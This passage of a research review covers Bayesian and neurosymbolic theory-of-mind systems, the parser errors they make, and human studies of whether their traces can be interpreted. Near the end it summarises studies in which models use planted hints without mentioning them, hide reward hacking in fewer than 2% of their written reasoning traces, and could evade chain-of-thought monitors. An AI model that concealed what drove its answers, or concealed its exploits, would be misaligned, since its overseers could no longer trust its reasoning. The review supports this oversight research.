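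A comparison is most informative when both sides use the same language model. In a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues, AutoToM used GPT-4o to choose the variables and estimate the probabilities for each question. On MMToM-QA, the household benchmark that came with BIP-ALM, AutoToM answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o alone answered 44.0% from the same text summary of the video. Across five benchmarks about people's beliefs and goals, AutoToM averaged 80.9% and GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4%.

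The gain was largest on questions with a lot to keep track of. The Hi-ToM benchmark asks where an object is, where somebody thinks it is, where somebody thinks somebody else thinks it is, and so on. For the object's real location, AutoToM was right 95% of the time and GPT-4o 92.5%. With four people's beliefs nested inside each other, AutoToM was right 55% of the time and GPT-4o 25%. On easy questions, the extra machinery could slightly reduce accuracy. In ToMi, a set of short stories, GPT-4o gave an object's real location correctly 100% of the time and AutoToM 93%.

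BIP-ALM's accuracy fell from 76.7% on MMToM-QA to 33.9% on MuMA-ToM, in which one person may be helping or hindering another. MuMA-ToM questions have three options, so BIP-ALM did about as well as guessing. Shi and colleagues attribute this to its fixed symbols and its lack of a variable for what one person wants for another. Their system, LIMP, scored 76.6% on MuMA-ToM. But *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists LIMP at only 55.3% on MMToM-QA, where guessing gives 50%. Each structure worked on only one benchmark, although both benchmarks show people looking for things in simulated apartments.

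Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, kept BIP-ALM's symbols and formula and replaced the network that supplies the likelihoods. They wanted to use Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, without fine-tuning it. Instead they fine-tuned a small model and applied the change in its probabilities to the large one:

new probability of an action ∝ large model's probability × (small model's probability after training / before training).

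Suppose the large model assigns a probability of 0.3 to somebody who wants a salmon opening the fridge, and training raised the small model's probability from 0.2 to 0.4. The small model's probability doubled, so the large model's 0.3 becomes 0.6. The small model's probability for all other actions fell from 0.8 to 0.6, so the large model's 0.7 becomes 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.525. Dividing by the total of 1.125 gives the fridge a probability of 0.53.

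This planner scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA, compared with 93.0% for people. Without the correction, the large model scored 69.4% in the same structure, lower than a fine-tuned model a fiftieth of its size. Most of the shortfall came from questions in which somebody opens a container and closes it without taking anything. The uncorrected large model was right on 21% of these, far below chance, and the correction raised that to about 76%. The structure did not prevent wrong answers when the network systematically misjudged one kind of action, and making the network bigger did not help.

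From the text alone, the planner scored 77.8%, while two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 61.5% and 55.6%. The planner also stayed at about 80% when the researchers moved the questions from the apartment to outer space, a medieval castle and three other settings. Such a system seems to handle a new setting much more easily than a new kind of motive, which caused BIP-ALM to fail.

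### The gap in 2026

Liao and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with and without a Bayesian structure. Their system, PIP-ToM, adds two checks to a calculation like AutoToM's. It keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did, so an event in another room cannot count as evidence about somebody's belief. It also sorts evidence by the kind of claim that evidence can support. In their example, Jessica knows a magazine is on the table but tells Kevin it is in the bedroom cabinet. Her answer looks like help unless the system accounts for what she knew.

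The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Liao and colleagues did not run AutoToM with GPT-5.4.

| Language model | MMToM-QA: alone | MMToM-QA: AutoToM | MMToM-QA: PIP-ToM | MuMA-ToM: alone | MuMA-ToM: AutoToM | MuMA-ToM: PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 83.0 | 95.0 | 63.6 | 81.4 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8 | – | 95.5 | 85.4 | – | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.2 | 65.0 | 84.2 | 48.3 | 37.8 | 85.1 |
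| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.0 | 62.7 | 87.3 | 47.8 | 30.1 | 83.9 |

PIP-ToM still helps GPT-5.4, but much less than it helps GPT-4o. On MMToM-QA, it added 51 points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 22 to GPT-5.4's. On MuMA-ToM, it added 29 and 9. GPT-5.4's gain on MMToM-QA comes almost entirely from questions about goals. Without PIP-ToM, GPT-5.4 answered 98% of belief questions correctly but only 50% of goal questions, which is what guessing would give. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may have narrowed the gap further.

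The two small models did worse on MuMA-ToM with AutoToM than alone. AutoToM's calculation relies on many judgements by the language model, and a weak model presumably gets enough of them wrong to make the result wrong. PIP-ToM avoided this, but part of its success comes from rules that its designers wrote for these kinds of question. It multiplies each likelihood by a factor from a fixed table and caps the result at 1. For example, a likelihood of 0.7 and a factor of 1.5 give 1.05, which is reduced to 1. A reader can follow that step, but the 1 no longer estimates how often a person would act that way. Removing these factors and the sorting of evidence lowered GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA from 95.0% to 83.6%.

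Scores from different papers may not be comparable. AutoToM scores 83.0% in the table but 75.5% in its developers' 2025 paper, presumably because they revised the system. Even a plain language model's score can vary a great deal. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and scored 61.4% on MMToM-QA, 17 points above the table's figure, and 41.8% on MuMA-ToM, 22 points below it.

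Yi and colleagues also asked which part of a structure affects accuracy. In their system, PDDL-Mind, a language model translates a story into a starting state and a list of actions in PDDL, the planning language that LIRAS also uses. An ordinary program carries out each action whose conditions hold and records the new state. The language model then answers from this record in its own words, without any Bayesian calculation.

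| GPT-4o, correct answers (%) | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| With the translation into PDDL | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| With the states recorded by the program | 88.3 | 88.8 |

Much of the gain therefore came from better tracking of events. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, whose accuracy on MMToM-QA rose from 69.4% to 90.9%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they track events poorly, and that reasoning about beliefs is a smaller problem than it had seemed from the scores.

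Bookkeeping errors don't explain all the failures, though. The researchers read 40 of the remaining ones, and in 27 the language model reasoned wrongly from a correct record. In one, Karen opened a microwave, saw some chips and left them there, and the model concluded that she was looking for chips. Inverse planning suits this case well, because a person who wants chips is unlikely to leave them. Liao and colleagues found the same division when they replaced the Bayesian step with direct matching of answers to evidence wherever they could. Accuracy on MMToM-QA's goal questions fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on belief questions did not change.

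### Five tasks with trained and prompted parsers

In most of these systems, the parser did not learn from the benchmark's answers. When a parser does learn that way, a higher score may not mean that its symbols are more accurate. Stein and colleagues compared trained pipelines with large pretrained models that received only instructions and a few examples. Both kinds of parser passed their symbols to a human-written program. The trained systems used Scallop or a similar method called ISED. The last column shows how often the trained system's symbols were right in cases where its answer was right and the prompted system, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, was wrong.

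| Task | Best trained pipeline (%) | Best prompted pipeline (%) | Trained symbols right, where only the trained system's answer was (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5 | 86.0 | – |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6 | 71.0 | – |
| Family relations in a text | 40.0 | 79.0 | 0 |
| Questions about simple solids | 75.0 | 90.0 | 14 |
| Species of a leaf | 82.3 | 50.9 | 16 |

The trained pipelines won on three tasks and lost on two. Larger prompted models generally came closer to the trained pipelines or overtook them. For instance, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the simple solids rose from 25% to 90% as its size grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The prompted models date from early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher than the prompted column shows.

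A noise test suggests that the trained parsers had partly learned the peculiarities of their datasets. Adding 3% random noise to the images, too little to make them hard for a person to read, lowered accuracy on handwritten arithmetic by 21 percentage points for the trained system and 6 for the prompted one. On leaves, the drops were 11 and 6 points.

The last column is more damaging. It shows what Stein and colleagues call "symbol hallucination", in which the parser reports symbols that do not appear to be in the input and the program turns them into the right answer. This includes reasoning shortcuts and cases where the rules are faulty and only wrong symbols can give the right answer. In a family relations example of the second kind, the prompted model extracted the correct facts from a story, but the program's rules were too limited to deduce the answer. The trained parser invented the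 fact that Benjamin is the son of Timothy, and the program then answered correctly.

The leaf task shows how a trace can reverse the order of a model's reasoning. Its program uses a plant database to identify the species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. One leaf in the dataset is folded and looks oblong, and Gemini labelled it that way. Scallop's parser labelled it "elliptical", the usual shape for that species. The trace presents the shape as the reason for naming the species, but the parser may well have recognised the species first and then output the shape that leads to it.

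Nobody had labelled the leaves' features, so the researchers asked ten people to judge Scallop's descriptions. For each feature, they chose 15 images that only Scallop had answered correctly and on which the two parsers disagreed about that feature. The participants rejected Scallop's description of the edge 59% of the time, of the shape 60% and of the texture 47%. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.32 for edges, 0.34 for shapes and only 0.05 for textures. The study is small, but it suggests that people mostly doubted Scallop's edges and shapes and could not reliably judge texture from a photograph. Readers would then have no reliable way to check a symbol such as "glossy", whichever parser produces it.

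This complicates any claim about a trade-off between accuracy and transparency. A fair comparison has to score the symbols along with the answers, because a system can gain accuracy by making its explanations false. From the answers alone, training on leaves seems to add about 31 percentage points of accuracy while keeping the explanation just as readable. But Scallop identified 81% of the leaves and Gemini 41%, so Scallop alone was right on at least 40 leaves in every 100. If its features were right for 16% of those, only about 6 of the 40 answers came with a correct explanation.

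Structure helped the prompted models in a more straightforward way. On family relations, Gemini with a program stayed accurate as the questions needed more steps, while Gemini reasoning in writing fell behind. The parser was not trained on answers, so the program could not push it towards convenient symbols.

### A misread object becomes a fact

The inference layer treats the parser's output as the state of the world. If the parser had mislabeled the wine glass that Emily walks past as a water glass, most of the evidence that she wanted a cupcake would have disappeared, and the trace would not show that anything was missing.

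Errors build up over a scene as they do over a long sum. Five objects with a shape, size, colour and material each make 20 symbols. If the parser gets each one right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole scene is right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

At 99.9% per symbol, it would be 0.98. By the same calculation, a prompted model that gets 86% of the five-digit sums right must read about 97% of the digits correctly, if its errors are independent and never cancel out.

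The 67% figure is the chance that a scene is entirely correct, and answers are usually more accurate than that. A question that depends on only four of the 20 symbols has a 92% chance of getting all four right. Errors may also cluster, for instance in dark pictures. In that case, more scenes are entirely correct at the same error rate per symbol, and the bad scenes contain several mistakes each.

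Strict rules can make a single mistake worse. In one of PDDL-Mind's failures, David walks to the fourth kitchen cabinet, opens and closes it, and starts to open the third. The language model had listed the fourth cabinet as a place instead of an object. The program's rules don't let a person open a place, so it silently stopped updating the record after David's walk. The model that answered the question then received a consistent record in which David hadn't looked into any cabinet, so it had none of the evidence that mattered.

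Perception is still a weak point of current models. They show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short image questions that people find easy, in seven categories ranging from reading text to visual tracking. The high scores on MMToM-QA are weak evidence about perception, because AutoToM and PIP-ToM received event records that an earlier stage had extracted from the video and text, and in BIP-ALM's experiments the simulator had marked the objects. A score of 95% therefore measures inference from a fairly clean record, which a pipeline in a real kitchen would first have to produce from a camera.

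### Missing words and wrong rules

A parser can make no mistakes and still lack a symbol for a cause that matters. Bayes' rule makes the omission hard to notice because it divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses. In the kitchen alarm example, the probability of a burglar was 0.64 given an open window and breaking glass, with the cat as the only alternative. Suppose a gust of wind could also have opened the window and knocked over a glass. If wind has a prior of 0.05, taken from the cat's 0.9, and a likelihood of 0.9, the burglar's probability falls to 0.48. Without a symbol for wind, the system reports 0.64, with no sign that a hypothesis is missing.

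Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *IntentVLM* about systems that recognise intentions from a fixed list. People often have social aims or several motives at once, which a single label cannot express. In their alternative, one video-language model proposes intentions in ordinary words, and another picks the most plausible of the best five. The system reached up to 80% accuracy on two benchmarks, which they describe as matching human performance. It can name an intention that no designer foresaw, but it cannot choose one that the first model left out. The choice happens inside a network, so a reader sees the five candidates and the winner but not the steps in between. The system also assumes that people neither deceive nor pursue impossible goals, which excludes Jessica's lie about the magazine.

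PDDL-Mind is less accurate when the language model writes the rules as well as translating the story. It normally uses rules that its designers wrote for seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. When GPT-4o wrote the rules before translating the story, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 74.9% on MMToM-QA and from 88.8% to 78.9% on MuMA-ToM. On both benchmarks, that was slightly worse than translating the story with the designers' rules and not running the program. The designers chose the seven actions to cover events that recur in these benchmarks, so a story in which somebody locks a cabinet or leaves a note would need more actions.

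### Too many plans, and the price of searching them

Even with the right words and rules, a model may have too many possibilities to consider. An average MMToM-QA apartment has about 16 containers and surfaces, which a person could search in 16! orders, or about 21 trillion. Rahimi and colleagues describe this rapid growth in possibilities as a persistent problem for inverse planning. LIRAS could calculate plans exactly because its figures moved on small grids.

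AutoToM also has to search for a model of the person. It can choose from 30 combinations of variables at each moment of a story, so a story with 23 moments allows 30²³ models, or about 10³⁴. Starting with the latest moment can avoid most of this search. In one example, Mark has looked for a salmon in the stove and four cabinets and is about to open the microwave. The last action alone gives a probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon is in the microwave, so AutoToM ignores the 22 earlier moments.

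Zhang and colleagues measured what this saves. Tokens are the word pieces a language model reads and writes, and a call is one request to the model.

| Moments considered | Tokens per question, MMToM-QA | Calls per question, MMToM-QA | Correct, MMToM-QA (%) | Correct, Hi-ToM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 6,400 | 13 | 74.3 | 44.5 |
| Added as needed | 14,400 | 31 | 75.5 | 72.5 |
| All | 57,200 | 117 | 76.5 | 69.0 |

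On MMToM-QA, an exhaustive search used four times as much compute as AutoToM's usual search and gained one percentage point in accuracy. The version that used the least compute was nearly as accurate on MMToM-QA, but it failed on Hi-ToM, where a nested belief depends on who was present earlier in the story. A developer who tuned the search on MMToM-QA alone could easily have chosen that version.

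PDDL-Mind needs only three calls per question because an ordinary program tracks the states with very little computation. In the published results, it is also more accurate than AutoToM on both household benchmarks. The reduction in calls depends on rules that its designers wrote by hand in advance, whereas AutoToM works out a new model for each question.

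## Do people understand the structure well enough to use it?

The accuracy scores of systems such as PDDL-Mind and AutoToM do not depend on anyone reading their records. To find out whether the records are useful, researchers have to give them to people who have a task to do, such as predicting the system's next answer, noticing a wrong one, finding the symbol that caused it, or deciding when to rely on the system. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another. The LIRAS evaluation measured how closely the system's answers resembled people's, and the ten people who judged leaf features did not have to use a trace.

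### Claims based on the design

Most claims of interpretability rest on how a system is built. Marra and colleagues judge whether a system is interpretable by design from the complexity of its reasoning and the meaning of its symbols, not from what readers do with a trace. Zhang and Sheng graded their 191 studies by whether the middle stage and the decision process were readable in principle. Koh and colleagues argued that concept bottleneck models would help people and machines work together, but Furby, Cunnington and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) that the experiments behind that argument involved no human participants.

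Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, checked such claims for temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when. They found 25 papers that called its formulas interpretable. None had tested this on anyone but its own authors, and only three cited any social science in support. One formula from this literature contains the condition G[470,491](z < 1.69), which means z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The notation is exact, but a reader still has to know what z is and why 1.69 matters.

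There seems to be no controlled study of people using a complete pipeline with a Bayesian inference layer. The closest evidence comes from concept bottleneck models. Other experiments test either a logical trace without a parser or a different kind of transparent model.

### Predicting the next answer

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum, so it resembles a very simple inference layer with no parser. Everyone received the same predictions, but some people saw two features and others saw eight, with the weights either visible or hidden. People who saw two features and their weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with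 people who saw no weights.

Long lists of symbols cause a similar problem. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, had 125 people mark which features they could see in a photograph. A weighted sum of the marked features then gave a score to each of four types of scene. With 8 features, people recognised 71.7% of those present and took about 17 seconds per picture. With 32, they recognised 56.8% and took 46 seconds. In both cases, the scores pointed to the model's actual choice about 64% of the time. People who had only seen example photographs guessed it 60% of the time and needed 12 seconds. The explanations described an ordinary network from outside, but they had the same form as the final stage of many bottleneck models, including the bird model of Koh and colleagues, which has 112 attributes.

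A newer paper, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), reports more favourable results, though the researchers were testing their own method. People used explanations to predict how a model would classify texts. On two tasks they were right 98% and 87% of the time, compared with 83% and 78% for an older method.

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested traces from a logic program, so their study covers only the inference layer. The 99 participants studied two classified examples with explanations, then classified six new ones without help, repeating the task for flowers, mushrooms and cacti. The full trace for one cactus attributed its slow growth to its many arms, short height, padded shape, few spines, flowers and thick stem. The researchers simplified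 such traces by grouping values that led to the same result, such as "water or mud", or by removing details that made no difference in the examples used. Grouping made people more accurate, although the overall effect was only just significant. Removing details had no significant effect on accuracy, but people who received traces with both changes answered faster. Neither change affected how useful people found the explanations.

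A clear rule can also do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) defines the effect of a learned rule as

explanatory effect = accuracy after studying the rule − accuracy after studying only the examples,

and calls the rule harmful if the result is negative. According to a conjecture in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), this happens when learning the rule means searching through more possibilities than working memory can handle. A rule also brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem with less background knowledge. If that is right, the complete circuit for a long sum would probably help nobody, even though each step is elementary.

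### Noticing a wrong answer

Being able to predict a model's output did not help people catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

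The researchers suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In a later experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the last experiment, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. A householder who is checking the arithmetic may likewise forget to look at the window.

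The task in the experiment by Siu and colleagues was closer to approving a shield's rules. Their 62 participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for one team. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. They were right 45% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%.

People tended to approve the rules whether or not the rules were sound, and did especially badly when the rules allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. This is dangerous in a safety check, where one bad plan matters more than many good ones. People did no better when they read the rules as a decision tree or in English, which they preferred, so unfamiliar notation was probably not the main problem.

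### Finding the faulty symbol

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of concept bottleneck models with people. It analysed results from 705 participants, of whom 363 decided whether emails were fraudulent and 342 told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. Some people worked alone, some saw the model's answer, and some also saw the six features it was based on, such as "time pressure" for an email or "striped chest" for a bird. A fourth group could change the features and see how the model's answer changed.

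| What people received | Emails: correct (%) | Sparrows: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76 | 73 |
| The model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| The answer and the features | 83 | 82 |
| The answer and features they could change | 83 | 83 |

Showing people the features made them more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the model's answer. The best groups also did little better than the 80% they would have scored by always following the model.

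People found some of the faulty symbols. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong features and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, where a feature such as "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. About a third of the people who could change features never did. The others must have changed roughly half of the wrong features on the sparrows and a third on the emails, though some of those changes may have been experiments rather than corrections.

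People who used the controls at least once were right 86% of the time on the sparrows, significantly more often than those who saw only the answer. They may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues think this cannot fully explain the result, because leaving out the people who never used the controls did not raise accuracy on the emails. The conditions were also favourable, since there were only six features and the researchers had chosen photographs that showed all of them.

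Finding a wrong symbol doesn't help much if the model gives it little weight. Furby and colleagues gave 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology a bottleneck model for skin lesions. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to the features, but only 14 of those changes altered the model's answer. The features were at least as accurate after the changes, but the model's answers mostly did not improve. The doctors apparently thought different features mattered from the ones the model weighted heavily. The corrections that Koh and colleagues tested came from a dataset, so they could include features a doctor might not think worth changing.

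### Deciding when to rely on it

A good explanation should make people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. There was some sign of this on the emails, where people who saw the model's features were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. On the sparrows, the significant gains over people working alone came only when the model was right, so the features may have helped mainly by making correct answers more convincing.

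The skin experts' results show why agreement is a poor measure of sensible reliance. When they changed features, they agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time, close to its 70% accuracy on those pictures. When they didn't, they agreed 82% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing features helped the experts adjust their trust. But the experts who changed features were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, so they may have disagreed with the model about as often as it was wrong, but on the wrong pictures. In a second study, 104 people played Blackjack with a model's advice. Changing features made players agree with the model more but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

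People may also see that a system uses the wrong evidence and not mind. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people the decisions of a simulated AI about whether a person near railway tracks was in danger. Each decision came with five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. Five matching backgrounds suggested that the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. An instruction video had warned that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other pictures. Even so, 40 people rated the AI about the same whether the backgrounds matched or varied, 14 preferred matching backgrounds, and 5 preferred varied ones. A symbol called red_light reveals even less about what triggered it than five pictures do, so readers seem unlikely to suspect a reasoning shortcut from the name alone.

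In an experiment on architectural styles in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), incorrect explanations made people less accurate both with the AI's help and when they later worked alone. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results from 32 people who judged whether a model had inspected products correctly. It counts an explanation as misleading if a person found it helpful but reached the wrong verdict. The bottleneck model's explanations were misleading in 3.1% of cases, less often than those of two systems that explain themselves in free text. Here too, the researchers were testing their own method.

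### Misreading a correct probability

The kitchen alarm's trace gives a likelihood of 0.8 for an open window and breaking glass if there is a burglar. The posterior, which is the probability of a burglar given that evidence, is 0.64, but it is easy to mistake the 0.8 for it. Psychologists have studied this confusion for decades, mostly with medical tests. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which only 4% of people worked out the correct posterior from probabilities, compared with 24% from natural frequencies, which are counts of cases.

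The alarm example is easier to follow with counts. Of 1,000 disturbances in the kitchen, burglars cause 100 and the cat causes 900. The window is open and glass breaks in both 80 of the burglar cases and 45 of the cat cases, so 80 of these 125 cases, or 64%, involve a burglar. A tree diagram also helps. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, adding a tree raised the share of correct answers from 6% to 22% for probabilities and from 42% to 60% for frequencies, compared with text alone.

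People in these experiments had to calculate the posterior themselves, whereas a pipeline calculates it for them. Using a trace is therefore probably easier than the results suggest, but a reader who confuses a likelihood with a posterior still can't sensibly dispute either number.

People also misjudge how learning of one cause should change the probability of another. In DeepProbLog's example with a burglary and an earthquake, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 to about 0.36 once the alarm rings. If we then learn that there was an earthquake, it falls back to 0.1, because the earthquake would have set off the alarm anyway. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, note that people usually lower their estimate too little in such cases. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* describes another common error.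 In this example, it would mean treating Mary's call as further evidence of a burglary when one already knows that the alarm rang. A reader who makes these errors could reject a correct posterior.

Asking readers whether an explanation is useful does not reveal such problems. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted the results correctly when they were given as percentages and almost 30% did when they were given as frequencies, yet people rated both formats equally useful. This weakens the evidence in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024), where users rated plain-language explanations of a medical probability model as more useful than those from an older method. Those ratings don't show whether users could have spotted a mistake.

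### Experts, interfaces and automatic checks

Lay readers may be the wrong people to test, since engineers or doctors would inspect most of these systems. Training can help. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly inferred the probability of breast cancer after a positive screening test, and 87% did so after learning to translate probabilities into frequencies. Expertise without such training is less reliable. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher on average, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

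Better interfaces also help, sometimes more than a formal notation does. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked a language model's solutions to school maths problems. The solutions had no parser or inference layer behind them, so they resemble a trace only in form. People detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary text, 80.6% when the text was divided into steps with coloured numbers and buttons, 82.5% with lines of simple code, and 85.6% with a diagram. Most of the improvement with code therefore came from the layout, and the code itself added only about two percentage points. Since 450 of the 500 solutions in the collection contained a planted error, the experiment provides little evidence about how often people would reject a correct one.

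Automatic checkers can take over the work that people do worst. In the capture-the-flag game, a program could search for a losing plan that the rules allow and show it to readers, so they wouldn't have to imagine every possible plan themselves. People still have to tell the program correctly what they want. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which studied misconceptions among people trained in temporal logic, warns that a tool will enforce a rule even if the users who wrote it misunderstand it.

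*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) tries to avoid this by having people label examples of behaviour and answer questions in ordinary language, instead of reading or writing formulas. A program then works out the formula from their answers and labels. Its developers have not yet tested it with human users.

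## Is it easier to inspect than a written chain of thought or a network's internals?

People often misread even a short, correct trace from a pipeline, but the alternatives also have problems. One alternative is to have a single large model write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. Another is to study the network itself and try to work out what its unlabelled numbers represent.

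### An answer that need not follow from the text

In a pipeline, the inference layer receives only symbols, not the picture. If red_light is true, the traffic rule makes the car stop, and nothing else can enter the calculation. A model that writes "the light is red, so the car must stop" can still use the whole picture when it produces the word "stop". The sentence may have led to the answer, or the network may have computed the answer first and then produced a reason to fit it. Even so, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treat such text as a way to interpret a model.

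A common test of a written chain of thought uses planted hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. When Anthropic ran this test in 2025, hints that had influenced the answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

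Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning texts that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These percentages are imprecise, because three ways of classifying the same texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users read.

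Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports that across more than 9,000 test cases, 11 leading models almost never mentioned the hints on their own, but said they had noticed them when asked directly. A follow-up question can therefore reveal more than the original text, but only if somebody already suspects a hint.

The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents models that justify answers after the fact when asked ordinary questions. Correct answers don't rule this out, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how unfaithful the reasoning was and whether the answer was right. The leaf classifier had the same weakness, since it named the right species from features that people rejected.

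### When the text carries the work

A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so these tests provide little evidence about problems that take many steps. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested whether answers depend on the written steps. The models tracked four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and wrote down the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue.

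For example, swapping the first two boxes turns A B C D into B A C D. Suppose Xin changes that line to D A C B, and the next step swaps the last two boxes. A model that relies on its text will write D A B C, and one that has kept track internally will write B A D C.

The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step through to the answer 16% to 18% of the time. The largest, with 14 billion, did so 97% to 100% of the time. Without written steps, every model that could do the task at all did no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps. On this task, changing a line of text has much the same effect as changing a symbol in a pipeline.

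Xin chose a puzzle in which every step is necessary, but most questions have steps that can be skipped. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed written steps one at a time from answers to medical questions. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and the removals improved answers about as often as they harmed them. The other 90% may still have contributed, because when two steps state the same fact, removing either one changes nothing. But a reader can't tell from the text which steps mattered.

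The case for using such text in oversight depends on this difference between easy and hard tasks. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to work out a complicated plan without writing some of it down, where a monitor can read it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Leading models scored well on both on difficult benchmarks. However, even if a person could derive the answer from the text, the model may have reached it another way. Emmons and colleagues also say their measure can't replace tests against models that deliberately evade a monitor.

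Young recounts that in the 2025 study of Claude and DeepSeek-R1, some training taught models to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, but their written reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. This is a particular concern for oversight because a model can carry out a short, simple exploit without writing out a plan.

### Reading the network itself

Research on circuits, the internal pathways that produce a particular output, tries to explain how a network gets from pixels to "red light", which neither a symbol nor a sentence in a chain of thought shows. The main obstacle is that a single unit in a network usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train an extra component that re-expresses the network's activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can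 name.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used such features to build a replacement model, a copy of a language model in which readable features stand in for some of the original parts. For a given input, they then draw a graph of which features influenced which others:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight of the connection from s to t.

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a parser has a feature for lit red lamps with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.1 to the red_light output, and a feature for walking people with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5. Multiplying activity by weight gives contributions of 0.2 and 1.5, so the walking-people feature contributed most to the symbol. This would expose a reasoning shortcut that does not appear in the trace.

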